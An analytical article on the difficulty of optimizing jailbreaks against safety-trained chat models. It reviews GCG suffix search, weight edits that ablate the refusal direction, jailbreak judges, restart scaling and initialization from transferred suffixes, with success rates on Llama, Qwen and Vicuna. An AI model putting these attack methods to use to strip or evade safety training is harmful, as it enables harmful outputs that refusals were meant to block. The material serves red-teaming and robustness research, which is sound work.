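# What the difficulty of optimizing jailbreaks reveals about the geometry of refusal

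## Refusal, adversarial suffixes and what "difficulty" means

Companies train their chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets around this refusal. One kind is the adversarial suffix, a string, usually meaningless to people, that an attacker adds after a request to make the model comply. Attackers find these strings with automated searches, which can run for hundreds of steps and still fail. Yet someone with a copy of the model can often switch off most of its refusals with one small internal edit, without searching over text.

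*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared the two routes on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. One model tested was the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. With Llama 2's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) in place, a suffix search called GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which started afresh for every request, succeeded on 34.5% of them. A single edit to the model's weights, the same for all requests, succeeded on 22.6%. Without the system prompt, the edit succeeded on 79.9%, but the comparison has no GCG figure for that condition. On Qwen 7B, an Alibaba model, both methods reached about 79%. The contrast between the two methods is therefore real but inconsistent across these tests.

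### Tokens, activations and access

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up an embedding for each token, which is a long list of numbers, or vector, that represents the token. Most language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, and every layer adds to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP transforms the result at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers the model computes while processing a text are its activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights, which are set during training, stay the same.

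After a model has learned to predict text, developers give it safety training. They adjust its weights further, using examples of good answers or comparisons between better and worse ones, until it helps with ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in a survey of jailbreaks that recent models refuse plainly harmful requests more reliably than the models on which researchers developed most attacks, but that this does not make them robust to an optimized attack.

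The internal edit uses the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for each kind of request, subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, and called the result the refusal direction. Removing every activation's component along that direction (directional ablation) stopped most refusals in 13 open chat models, all from 2024 or earlier, and editing the weights can make the removal permanent. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies nearly the same method to the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but contrasts refused with answered prompts instead of harmful with harmless ones, and checks the direction by adding and removing it.

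Both routes need white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the weights and can read activations and compute gradients, so access does not explain the gap between them. (A black-box attacker can only send text and read replies.) The difference is that the edit changes the activations directly, while a suffix can affect them only through tokens.

### From character flips to GCG

Suffix searches descend from work on fooling text classifiers. A gradient gives the slope of a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the output the attacker wants, with respect to each input number. Text has no slopes, because no character is slightly more "b" than "a". Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, got around this by writing each character as a one-hot vector, all zeros except for a single 1, and taking the gradient with respect to that vector. For a swap from character $a$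 to character $b$, the estimated change in the loss $J$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}.$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network are therefore enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap, whereas the naive method needs a separate run for each. Against a news classifier, the attack had to change about 4% of the characters on average.

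*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used the same estimate to search for strings that work on any input. Adding a single word could cut a model's accuracy on one class of a reasoning test from about 90% to under 1%. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) instead used the search to find prompts that bring out what a model has already learned. It uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens, then measures the exact effect of each one.

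Searches of this family did poorly against safety-trained chat models until GCG. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) made what they call a seemingly minor change to AutoPrompt. At each step, GCG considers swaps at every position in the suffix, while AutoPrompt picks one position in advance. The loss is the negative log-probability that the model opens its reply with an agreeable phrase. Given 500 steps to find a single suffix for 25 requests on Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 88% of the requests and AutoPrompt on 36%. Two other methods, which optimize continuous stand-ins for tokens, succeeded on none. The model and its refusal behavior were the same for all four methods, so the differences in success rate came entirely from the search method.

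### What to count

"Difficulty" can mean several quantities, which don't always rise and fall together. The simplest is the number of steps to the first success. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this count, called "steps-to-flip", to compare refusal in ordinary chat with refusal when the model acts through tools. A value of zero means that the first token swap was enough. The comparison covers only requests that the model refused in both settings, so that a general willingness to comply isn't mistaken for fragile refusal. If a run never succeeds, its count is unknown except that it would exceed the cap, which was 40 steps here.

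Most papers report the attack success rate instead, the share of requests on which the attack works within a fixed budget. That number treats a success at step 3 and a success at step 499 alike. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a discounted score for each request,

$$Z = \max\{0,\; S - c\,(K/N)^2\},$$

where $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $K$ is the number of extra steps, $N$ is the most allowed, and $c$ is 0.2. For GCG, $K$ marks the step that produced the lowest loss. With 250 steps, GCG's rate on Vicuna 7B (an open chat model from 2023) drops from 54% to 45.3%. The size of the drop is informative. If $N$ is the full budget, the successful runs on the three models tested reached their lowest loss at around step 220 on average, in the root-mean-square sense. Menon and Cheng remark that the best suffix often turns up early, but their own figures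 point to searches that were still improving when the budget ran out.

Restarts take additional compute, because a search depends on random choices and one run may fail where the next succeeds. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, ran GCG from 100 random seeds on each of 100 requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. If independent attempts each succeed with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, which grows quickly with $K$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that this effect had distorted a published comparison. An attack that only varied the model's sampling settings had scored 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG, but it was allowed 392 responses per request and GCG was allowed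 one. With 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per response becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

The computing time needed to find a jailbreak depends on the search method as much as on the model. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) reports a 33-fold speed-up over GCG, and a higher success rate, with a search that uses mixtures of tokens for most of its run.

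Finally, a suffix can work on requests other than the one that produced it. On Llama 2 7B, the single suffix that Zou and colleagues fitted to 25 requests also worked on 84% of 100 new ones. When GCG instead optimized a separate suffix for each request, it succeeded on only 56%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the shared search did more computing per step, but they do show that a universal suffix need not be harder to find than a specific one. Ball and colleagues also found that some suffixes fail on their own request and succeed on others, so a search that counts as a failure may have produced a working jailbreak.

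### Who decides that an attack worked

All of these measures except running time depend on a judge, the rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a jailbreak. The oldest kind of judge is a list of refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reproduces the list from the early GCG work, which includes "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "illegal". An attack succeeds if the response contains none of the listed phrases, so this method counts gibberish as a jailbreak but misses a fully compliant answer that mentions that the act is illegal.

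A classifier is a model trained on labelled responses to output a verdict or a risk score, so its errors depend on its training examples. A general language model can also judge responses by following written instructions. Under StrongREJECT, one widely used set of instructions, a refusal scores zero and any other answer gets the average of its ratings for how specific and how convincing it is, so vague or incoherent replies score low.

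Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied one judge of each kind to the same GCG responses, 50 per model:

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 34% | 90% | 74% |
| Classifier | 4% | 36% | 24% |
| Language model | 18% | 34% | 28% |

No fixed correction converts one row into another, because the classifier is the strictest judge on Llama 2 but slightly more lenient than the language model on Vicuna. The baseline also matters, because the language-model judge found that Vicuna complied with 24% of the requests without any attack, so GCG's 34% is a gain of only ten percentage points.

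Chouldechova and colleagues show that if a judge correctly labels true successes at rate TPR and wrongly passes failures at rate FPR, an attack with true success probability $\alpha$ will score $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$ on average. In their example with two models, attacks truly succeed 50% of the time on both and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of error on each. They suspect that nonsense suffixes are especially prone to such judging errors, because the suffixes can cause a model to produce rambling replies that a judge misclassifies as compliance.

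Rankings of models hold up better than rankings of attacks when the judge changes. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares a keyword judge with a language-model judge across 79 models and finds different success levels but similar rankings of the models (a rank correlation of 0.87). In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, however, translating requests into rarely used languages ranked first of eight attacks when judged by refusal phrases and last when judged by the language model. Researchers have also begun to test judges before choosing one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how candidate judges for the benchmark JailbreakBench were compared with human labels on 200 prompts and responses. Llama-3-70B was chosen partly because it rarely classified harmless replies as jailbreaks. Ball and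 colleagues used that judge and found that it agreed with people 98.65% of the time.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

A model may still prove hard to attack when the judge is sound and the budget is stated. One explanation is that the token space is hard to search. Zou and colleagues take this view, contrasting text with images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. If they are right, a better search should make the same model much easier to attack. The task should also become easy when the search can use mixtures of tokens, and hard again when those mixtures are converted to real tokens. Finally, the same search should struggle to reach goals unrelated to safety, but there is some evidence against this. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports a search for suffixes that push a model's activations in a chosen direction. Suffixes aimed against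 refusal produced more jailbreaks than no suffix did, but they steered much more weakly than suffixes aimed at making the model write German. However, the refusal test used only 22 prompts, and German may be an unusually easy target because a suffix can simply contain German words.

Refusal may instead have a complicated geometry, so that a suffix has to change many things at once. In that case, deleting a single direction should leave much of refusal intact, different successful suffixes should change the activations in different ways, and the search should stay hard even without the restriction to real tokens. Cakar and colleagues use suffix search to investigate this. On Llama 2 7B, suppressing the refusal direction at all layers and positions worked better than suppressing it only at the most influential place, and they conclude that refusal is spread across the network. They also call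 its representation "geometrically simple", which is compatible with that conclusion because the same direction can recur in many places.

The explanation that would matter most for safety is that undoing refusal takes a large change to the response, the network or the weights. If so, attacks should grow harder as safety training proceeds, and a model that resists suffixes should also resist other kinds of pressure. The evidence from Llama 2 is mixed. Under its default system prompt, it resists both the search and the internal edit far better than Qwen 7B does, which fits this explanation. Without the system prompt, the edit works about equally well on both models. Simply repeating a request can also get a harmful answer from Llama 2. When Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to the 7B model 100 times each, with no suffix, the language-model judge found at least one harmful answer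 for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

These explanations can all be partly true, and some results fit more than one. Cakar and colleagues found that larger models withstood their attacks and took this as consistent with better safety training. But they had limited compute, and each step uses more of it on a larger model, so the attacks could also have failed just because searching the token space took too much compute.

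## How a suffix search works and why its gradient is a poor guide

Following GCG through one step shows how discrete tokens make a suffix search difficult.

The attacker first picks a target opening, a short phrase in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. If $x$ is the request followed by the suffix, and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are the tokens of the target opening, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(y_j \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}).$$

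The loss is zero when the model is certain to begin its reply with the target, and it grows as that becomes less likely. Zou and colleagues make the target restate the request because a suffix could otherwise lower the loss by changing the subject. For example, a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make it start with an agreeable word. Even with this precaution, the loss measures only how likely the opening is, and a model can begin agreeably without going on to produce anything harmful.

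The next step is to find a suffix with a low loss. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. GCG changes one token at a time, which leaves 640,000 possible swaps at every step. Testing each swap would take a separate run of the model, so GCG uses the gradient to choose which ones to test.

To get a gradient, GCG treats each token as a one-hot vector, as HotFlip did with characters. *ADAPT* (2026), which searches for text that activates chosen features inside a model, explains why this works. A model normally looks up a token's embedding in a table, and this step can't be differentiated with respect to the token. Multiplying the one-hot vector by the same table gives the same embedding through a differentiable operation. The gradient therefore contains a number for every vocabulary token at every position in the suffix. GCG assumes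 that this number predicts how the loss would change if that token were placed there.

At each position, GCG shortlists the tokens with the most negative gradient values. It draws a random sample of swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each to measure the actual loss, and adopts the swap with the lowest loss. Then it computes a new gradient and repeats the process. The loss can rise from one step to the next, because even the best swap tested may be worse than the current suffix. The original experiments tested 512 swaps per step for 500 steps, a total of 256,000 evaluations, as Li, Li and colleagues calculate in *Faster-GCG* (2024). Yet each sample covers less than 0.1% of the swaps available at that step.

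The search thus uses the gradient only to choose which candidates to test. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with the output of a learned predictor and leaves the exact test of the candidates unchanged.

### Why the estimate fails for tokens

To estimate a function's value at some distance $d$ from the point $a$, one extends its slope at $a$ in a straight line:

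$$f(a+d) \approx f(a) + d\cdot\nabla f(a).$$

This linear approximation is exact if $f$ is linear. Otherwise, the error depends on how sharply $f$ curves and how long the step $d$ is. For a smooth function and small steps, the error is roughly proportional to the square of the step's length. Making the step a tenth as long cuts the predicted change to a tenth but the error to about a hundredth, so the approximation is nearly right for small enough steps.

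Attackers of image classifiers can take small steps. In *Functional Homotopy*, Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) contrast this with token swaps, which can't be made small. Training determines where each token's embedding lies, so the new one is often far from the old one, and the points in between don't correspond to any token. Wang and colleagues also prove that GCG's top-ranked token is the best choice if the linear approximation holds. So the weakness is in the approximation, and using the same estimate more cleverly can't remove it.

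A toy case shows how the ranking goes wrong. Suppose each token's embedding is a single number $e$ and the loss is $(e-1)^2$. The current token is at $e=0$, where the loss is 1 and the slope is $-2$. The two possible replacements are at $e=1$ and $e=3$.

| Candidate | Predicted change | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e=1$ | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| $e=3$ | −6 | −5 | 4 |

Switching to the token at 1 would reduce the loss from 1 to zero, and switching to the token at 3 would raise it to 4, yet the gradient predicts three times as large a decrease for the token at 3. Both predicted losses are negative, which is impossible for a square. The slope gives the right direction, but the error is exactly $d^2$, which is 1 for the nearer token and 9 for the farther one. If the attacker could move to $e=0.01$, the predicted change would be −0.02 and the actual change −0.0199.

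The same thing can happen with real embeddings, which have thousands of dimensions. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the current embedding $v$, the predicted effect of swapping in a token with embedding $w$ is $g\cdot(w-v)$. That product can be strongly negative because $w-v$ points in a good direction, or just because $w-v$ is long. *TAO-Attack* (2026) calls this a fundamental issue with GCG, whose ranking can favor large swaps that point in a poor direction. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses similar methods to find tokens that language models mishandle, searches only tokens near the current one because the linear approximation is more accurate there.

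Li and colleagues tested the gradient's ranking within the shortlist by optimizing a one-token suffix for 100 steps. At every tenth step, they compared the gradient's ranking of the 64 shortlisted tokens with their ranking by actual loss. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the result was 0.044. Adding a penalty for distance from the current token raised it to 0.285. (In the toy case, any penalty above 2 per unit of distance puts the token at 1 ahead of the token at 3.) The experiment was small, with 640 data points, and agreement could differ for a suffix of normal length.

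The penalty also helps in full-length attacks. Li and colleagues combined it with two other changes, sampling higher-ranked candidates more often and never testing the same suffix twice. On Llama 2 7B, this search succeeded 66.0% of the time with the distance penalty and 59.2% without it. The full version needed 32,000 evaluations per request to do as well as GCG did with 256,000. If the number of evaluations measures difficulty, Llama 2 became eight times easier to attack without any change to its weights.

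GCG's exact tests protect it from the gradient's worst errors. In the toy case, a search that adopted the top-ranked token would swap in the one at 3. GCG would test both tokens and choose the one at 1, if both had made the shortlist and the sample. HotFlip does rely on the top-ranked token, and it came last by a wide margin in a comparison of 14 search methods in *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026). GCG's tests require hundreds of extra model runs at every step.

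The gradient may be better at showing which position to change. The predicted effect of a swap is the sum of $g\cdot w$ and $-g\cdot v$. The second term is the same for every candidate at a given position, so it doesn't affect the shortlist there, but it differs between positions. A large positive $g\cdot v$ suggests that the current token is keeping the loss up. GCG samples positions at random. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) followed GCG for 1,000 steps and found that the swaps with the lowest loss usually replaced tokens whose own gradient was positive. Its modified search changes only those positions, and it raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B from 54% to 74%. The modified search also swaps several tokens at once, so the choice of position can't be credited with the whole gain.

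### Checking the gradient against every token

Wang and colleagues tested how closely the gradient's ranking of tokens matches their true ranking by measured loss. For each of 20 harmful requests, they picked four suffix positions at random, tried every token in the model's vocabulary at each position, and recorded the loss. For Llama-3 8B, which has 128,256 tokens, this comes to more than ten million trials. They then compared the gradient's ranking and a random ranking with the true one, using rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to tokens near the top.

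| Model | Gradient ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.517 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.506 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.503 | 0.498 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.507 | 0.50 |

For image classifiers, the gradient ranking typically scores above 0.90. For tokens it is barely better than chance.

Random orderings score 0.50 because the measure averages the overlap over all depths, down to the bottom of the list. A measure that concentrated on the top would score them near zero, since two random orderings of 32,000 tokens share almost nothing in their first few hundred places. The experiment therefore shows that the gradient orders the vocabulary as a whole very badly, but not whether the shortlist, the only part GCG uses, is any better than a random selection of tokens. The figure of 0.044 from *Faster-GCG* doesn't settle this either, because it concerns the order of tokens already on the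 shortlist.

A shortlist can rank swaps very poorly and still speed up the search. Suppose that one swap in 1,000 would make real progress. A random sample of 512 swaps then has a 40% chance of containing at least one. If the shortlist doubles the share of good swaps to two in 1,000, the chance rises to 64%, so the search makes progress on many more of its steps. Yet 99.8% of the shortlist is still useless, and an overlap score for the whole vocabulary would hardly change. If good swaps were more common, say one in 50, a random sample would almost always contain several, and a better shortlist would add little.

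### What happens without the gradient

To find out what the gradient contributes, Wang and colleagues compared GCG with a version that picks its candidate swaps at random but still tests them and keeps the best. They ran both on 200 harmful requests and used a classifier to judge the results.

| Model | Search | Success after 500 steps | Success after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | GCG | 44.5% | 59.0% |
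| Llama-3 8B | Random swaps | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | GCG | 53.5% | 63.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Random swaps | 28.0% | 37.5% |

(An appendix to the same paper gives 69.5% instead of 63.5% for GCG on Llama 2.) On Mistral and Vicuna, both searches succeeded on at least 98.5% of the requests within 500 steps. We would expect this pattern if useful swaps are common in weakly defended models and rare in the two Llamas. The overlap scores don't help predict where the gradient matters. Llama-3 has the highest score of the four models, but after 500 steps the gradient adds 11 percentage points to its success rate, compared with 25.5 for Llama 2.

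Comparing GCG with random swaps by number of steps favors GCG, because computing a gradient takes time. Wang and colleagues found that a GCG step took 85% longer than a random one, so 500 GCG steps take about as long as 925 random steps. On Llama-3, random swaps would have reached between 33.5% and 47.0% in that time, probably close to 45%, which is about level with GCG's 44.5%. On Llama 2, GCG's 53.5% is still far above the 37.5% that random swaps reached after 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that token gradients offer only a marginal improvement over random selection, which fits their result on Llama-3 but not their result on Llama 2.

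The 85% figure is questionable. Zou and colleagues say that testing candidates takes by far the largest share of GCG's computation. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, which is very little next to 512 forward passes. The overhead Wang and colleagues measured probably comes from their software or the number of swaps tested per step. If computing gradients adds almost no time in an implementation, it is fair to compare the methods at equal steps, and GCG leads that comparison on both Llama models.

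Ben-Tov and Sharif avoided this problem by capping every search at the same number of arithmetic operations, roughly what one original GCG run uses. They also tested newer models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B. For each of 15 harmful requests and three random seeds, they ranked the 14 methods by the lowest loss reached. PAL is a GCG variant that samples its candidates slightly differently, and RAL is the same as PAL but with random numbers in place of the gradient. PAL had an average rank of about 3 and RAL about 5, and a gap of more than 1.48 is statistically significant. So the gradient helps, even when the computation it requires counts toward the cap. But GCG's average rank was about 4.5, close to RAL's, so a small change in how the search samples candidates was enough to make up for having no gradient.

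Ranks don't measure how far apart the losses were, so this benchmark can't show how much easier the gradient makes an attack. The ranking by loss did agree closely with a ranking by how harmful the model's replies were (a correlation of 0.90), which suggests that the result doesn't depend on using loss as the measure.

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, found no clear benefit from the gradient, but they studied a different kind of resistance. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is processing for someone else, such as a web page. Some defenses fine-tune the model to ignore such instructions. The researchers suspected that GCG fails against one of these defenses because its gradients are of little use. To test this, they ran searches with and without gradient guidance on 50 examples, using the same starting suffixes,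 500 steps and 512 candidates per step. The goal was to make the model output one fixed, harmless word.

For each example, they subtracted the best loss of the unguided search from the best loss of the guided one, so a negative difference means the gradient helped. With the least averaging over repeated runs, the mean difference was 0.7 and the standard deviation across examples was 8.4. With the most averaging, the mean was −0.2 and the standard deviation was 2.5. Single runs are evidently very noisy, since a difference of 8.4 in loss means the target word is more than 4,000 times as probable after one search as after the other. A comparison based on a handful of single runs could therefore have favored either method.

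Even the averaged result is consistent with a modest effect. With 50 examples and a standard deviation of 2.5, the mean is uncertain by about 0.7 in either direction, so the gradient could be lowering the loss by as much as 0.9. That would make the target word about two and a half times as probable, which would fit the modest advantage that Ben-Tov and Sharif found. An advantage is also harder to detect when both searches mostly fail, and GCG had made almost no progress in the original tests of this defense. Pandya and colleagues suspect that the loss landscape is poorly suited to this kind of search. Their result is good evidence that the gradient isn't a strong guide, but it doesn't show how much the gradient contributes to attacks on refusal.

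The choice of search can change which model appears harder to attack. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, 37.5% of attacks succeeded on Llama 2 after 1,000 random-swap steps, compared with 47.0% on Llama-3. Under GCG, Llama-3 was slightly more resistant. Chance could explain part of these small gaps. The gap was much larger with AutoDAN, which evolves new jailbreaks from hand-written ones. It succeeded on 61.5% of the requests on Llama 2 but only 19.5% on Llama-3. Llama-3's resistance to AutoDAN is a misleading measure of how firmly it refuses, because the other searches succeeded much more often.

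A model's age also doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to jailbreak. Li and colleagues' *Faster-GCG* reports results for ordinary GCG run with an eighth of its usual tests per step. The attack succeeded 58.2% of the time on Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, and 77.9% on Qwen3.5-4B, released in February 2026. The rate on Qwen3.5-4B fell to 30.5% when the model reasoned before answering.

### What the hardness proof covers

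Wang and colleagues also prove that finding the best input for a language model is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method that solves any NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. At first sight, this seems to explain why suffix search takes so long.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether some assignment of values satisfies every condition at once. Wang and colleagues show how to turn any such problem into a small neural network. Each variable becomes an input that is 0 or 1. The condition above becomes the sum $a+(1-b)+c$, which is 0 if the condition fails and at least 1 if it holds. The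 network caps each sum at 1, using

$$s(z)=\text{ReLU}(z)-\text{ReLU}(z-1),$$

where $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. It then adds up the capped values of all $k$ conditions and reverses the sign. The output can reach $-k$ only if every condition holds. Finding the input with the lowest output therefore settles whether the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

The last step is to place this network inside a language model, so that a lower output means a higher probability of the target opening. This is allowed because the theorem covers models of any architecture. A search that could quickly find the best suffix for every possible model would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

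Because the theorem covers every conceivable model, it is a worst-case result, and most individual cases may be easy. The proof encodes a 3-SAT problem in the network's weights, so a hard problem gives a network that is hard to search. Llama 2's weights come from training on text, and the theorem gives no reason to think that they encode such a problem. NP-hardness also describes how the required time grows as problems get larger without limit, whereas an attacker faces one model of fixed size and a suffix of fixed length. And the 3-SAT construction requires finding the lowest possible output, while an attacker can stop at any suffix that works, and there may be a great many.

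The proof does not depend on safety training either. The theorem also applies to a model that has never learned to refuse, and to a search for text that makes a model write a poem. It applies to both Vicuna and Llama 2, yet random swaps succeeded on 99.5% of requests to Vicuna within 500 steps and on 28.0% of requests to Llama 2. Llama 2's particular weights must therefore make it harder to attack. Wang and colleagues infer from the theorem that an efficient search will have to exploit the structure of the specific problem. Their homotopy method does so by attacking weakened copies of the model first.

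## What restarts, starting points and continuous relaxation show about the search space

GCG changes one token at a time, so it can get stuck at a local minimum, a suffix where no single swap lowers the loss but changing several tokens at once would.

A toy search shows how this happens. The suffix has three positions, each holding token A or B, and the loss depends only on the number of Bs.

| Number of Bs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
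|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The best suffix is BBB. From AAA, every swap raises the loss from 2 to 3. GCG would make one of these swaps anyway, but the best swap from there leads back to AAA, so the search goes back and forth. From any suffix with two Bs, the best swap leads to BBB. Four of the eight starting suffixes therefore lead to BBB and the other four to AAA. Continuing a run that started from one of those other four never reaches BBB, but restarting from a random suffix has an even chance of reaching it.

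Real runs often start from the same string and end in different places because each run tests a different random sample of swaps. Once two runs have adopted different tokens, their gradients and shortlists also differ, so they diverge further. A run can also stall without being at a local minimum if its samples keep missing the few swaps that would help. Testing more swaps per step would fix this, but it wouldn't free a run stuck at a local minimum like AAA.

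### How success grows with restarts

If each run on a single request succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $K$ independent runs succeeds is $1-(1-p)^K$. The success rate on a test set is the average of this probability over its requests, so it depends on how $p$ varies among them.

Two test sets can have the same average single-run success rate of 10.5% with different success rates on individual requests. In the even set, every request has $p=0.105$. In the split set, half the requests have $p=0.2$ and half have $p=0.01$.

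| Restarts | Even set | Split set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 42.6% | 36.1% |
| 20 | 89.1% | 58.5% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 81.7% |

After 20 restarts, the attack has succeeded on almost all of the easy half of the split set but on only 18% of the hard half. When success rate is plotted against the number of restarts, a curve that climbs quickly to 100% means the difficulty is spread evenly across requests, and one that flattens early means it is concentrated in a few. The success rate for single runs can't distinguish the two cases.

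Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the general relationship. A simple case gives the idea. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after $k$ attempts is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

The failure rate on each request falls exponentially with the number of attempts $k$, but doubling $k$ only about halves the average failure rate across requests. After many attempts, almost all the remaining failures come from requests where each attempt has a tiny probability $p$ of succeeding. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average failure rate falls as a power law, in proportion to $k^{-b}$, if the density of requests near $p=0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. They also prove the converse under mild assumptions.

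They checked this on data from best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes random changes to a request until one version gets a harmful answer. Llama 3 8B's success rate rose faster than a power law, because all 159 requests got a harmful answer within the budget, leaving no group of very hard requests to slow the rise.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses these curves for prediction. It estimates the spread of $p$ from 100 attempts per request and predicts the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the restart formula gave an error of 12 points and never overestimated the success rate. That method treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible, although a request with $p=0.01$ has a 37% chance of failing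 all 100.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes did better on the first attempt than random changes to letters. The random changes overtook it by the fifteenth attempt and reached 92.6% success after 1,000, compared with 75.2% for the suffix writer.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the curve is a power law. The paper's main attack adds random noise to a request's token embeddings, with up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests. Under a power law, the exponent $b$ would stay constant, but it rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. Then the failure rate began to fall exponentially. Biroli attributes the exponential fall to the size of the test set, because once only the hardest request is left, the curve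 depends on that request alone. The far end of a success curve may therefore be a poor guide to the model in general.

Biroli's fits include a real counterpart to the even and split sets. On Qwen2.5-3B, the middle two-thirds of requests had success probabilities of roughly 3% to 8% per attempt. On Llama-3.1-8B, the range was about 1% to 42%, with a similar midpoint. We can't use these figures to rank the two models, because Biroli adjusted the noise separately for each. The figures also depend on a lenient judge. When people checked the Qwen replies it had counted as successes, only 14% were harmful.

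Biroli excludes GCG from the theory because each GCG step depends on the one before. Complete GCG runs with different seeds are still independent attempts on the same request, so the restart formula and the averaging argument apply to them, but the fitted exponents don't. Estimating the spread of $p$ for suffix search takes many runs per request, such as the 100 that Ball and colleagues ran.

The attempts also have to differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an attack that sent the same text 100 times to a model set to give its most likely answer. The replies could differ only because of small irregularities in how the server batched its work, so the 100 attempts amounted to little more than one. The paper recommends reporting how many distinct replies the attempts produced.

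### Starting from a suffix that worked elsewhere

The choice of starting string can matter more than the number of restarts. In *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on 50 requests from four kinds of starting string. Two were uninformative, one a repeated punctuation mark and the other random tokens. The other two were suffixes from earlier attacks on 25 different requests, chosen either at random or for having the lowest loss on the new request.

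| Starting string | Llama 2 7B: success | Llama 2 7B: median steps | Vicuna 7B: success | Vicuna 7B: median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 22% | 340 | 96% | 39 |
| Repeated punctuation | 50% | 185 | 98% | 30 |
| Earlier suffix, random choice | 78% | 122 | 96% | 12 |
| Earlier suffix, lowest loss | 100% | 2 | 98% | 3 |

(The medians count only successful runs.) The same search succeeded on Llama 2 between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on where it started. From the right starting point it found a working suffix for every request, so the low figures don't mean that such suffixes were rare or absent. Llama 2 was hard to attack because a search from an uninformative start had to move a long way to reach one.

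The experiment exaggerates the effect somewhat. LeVi and colleagues tested only 16 swaps per step instead of GCG's usual 512, which makes a good starting point more valuable, and they counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. The two-step median also excludes the computation used for the 25 earlier attacks. An attacker would need to run those only once, so the method could help with thousands of requests but not with a single one.

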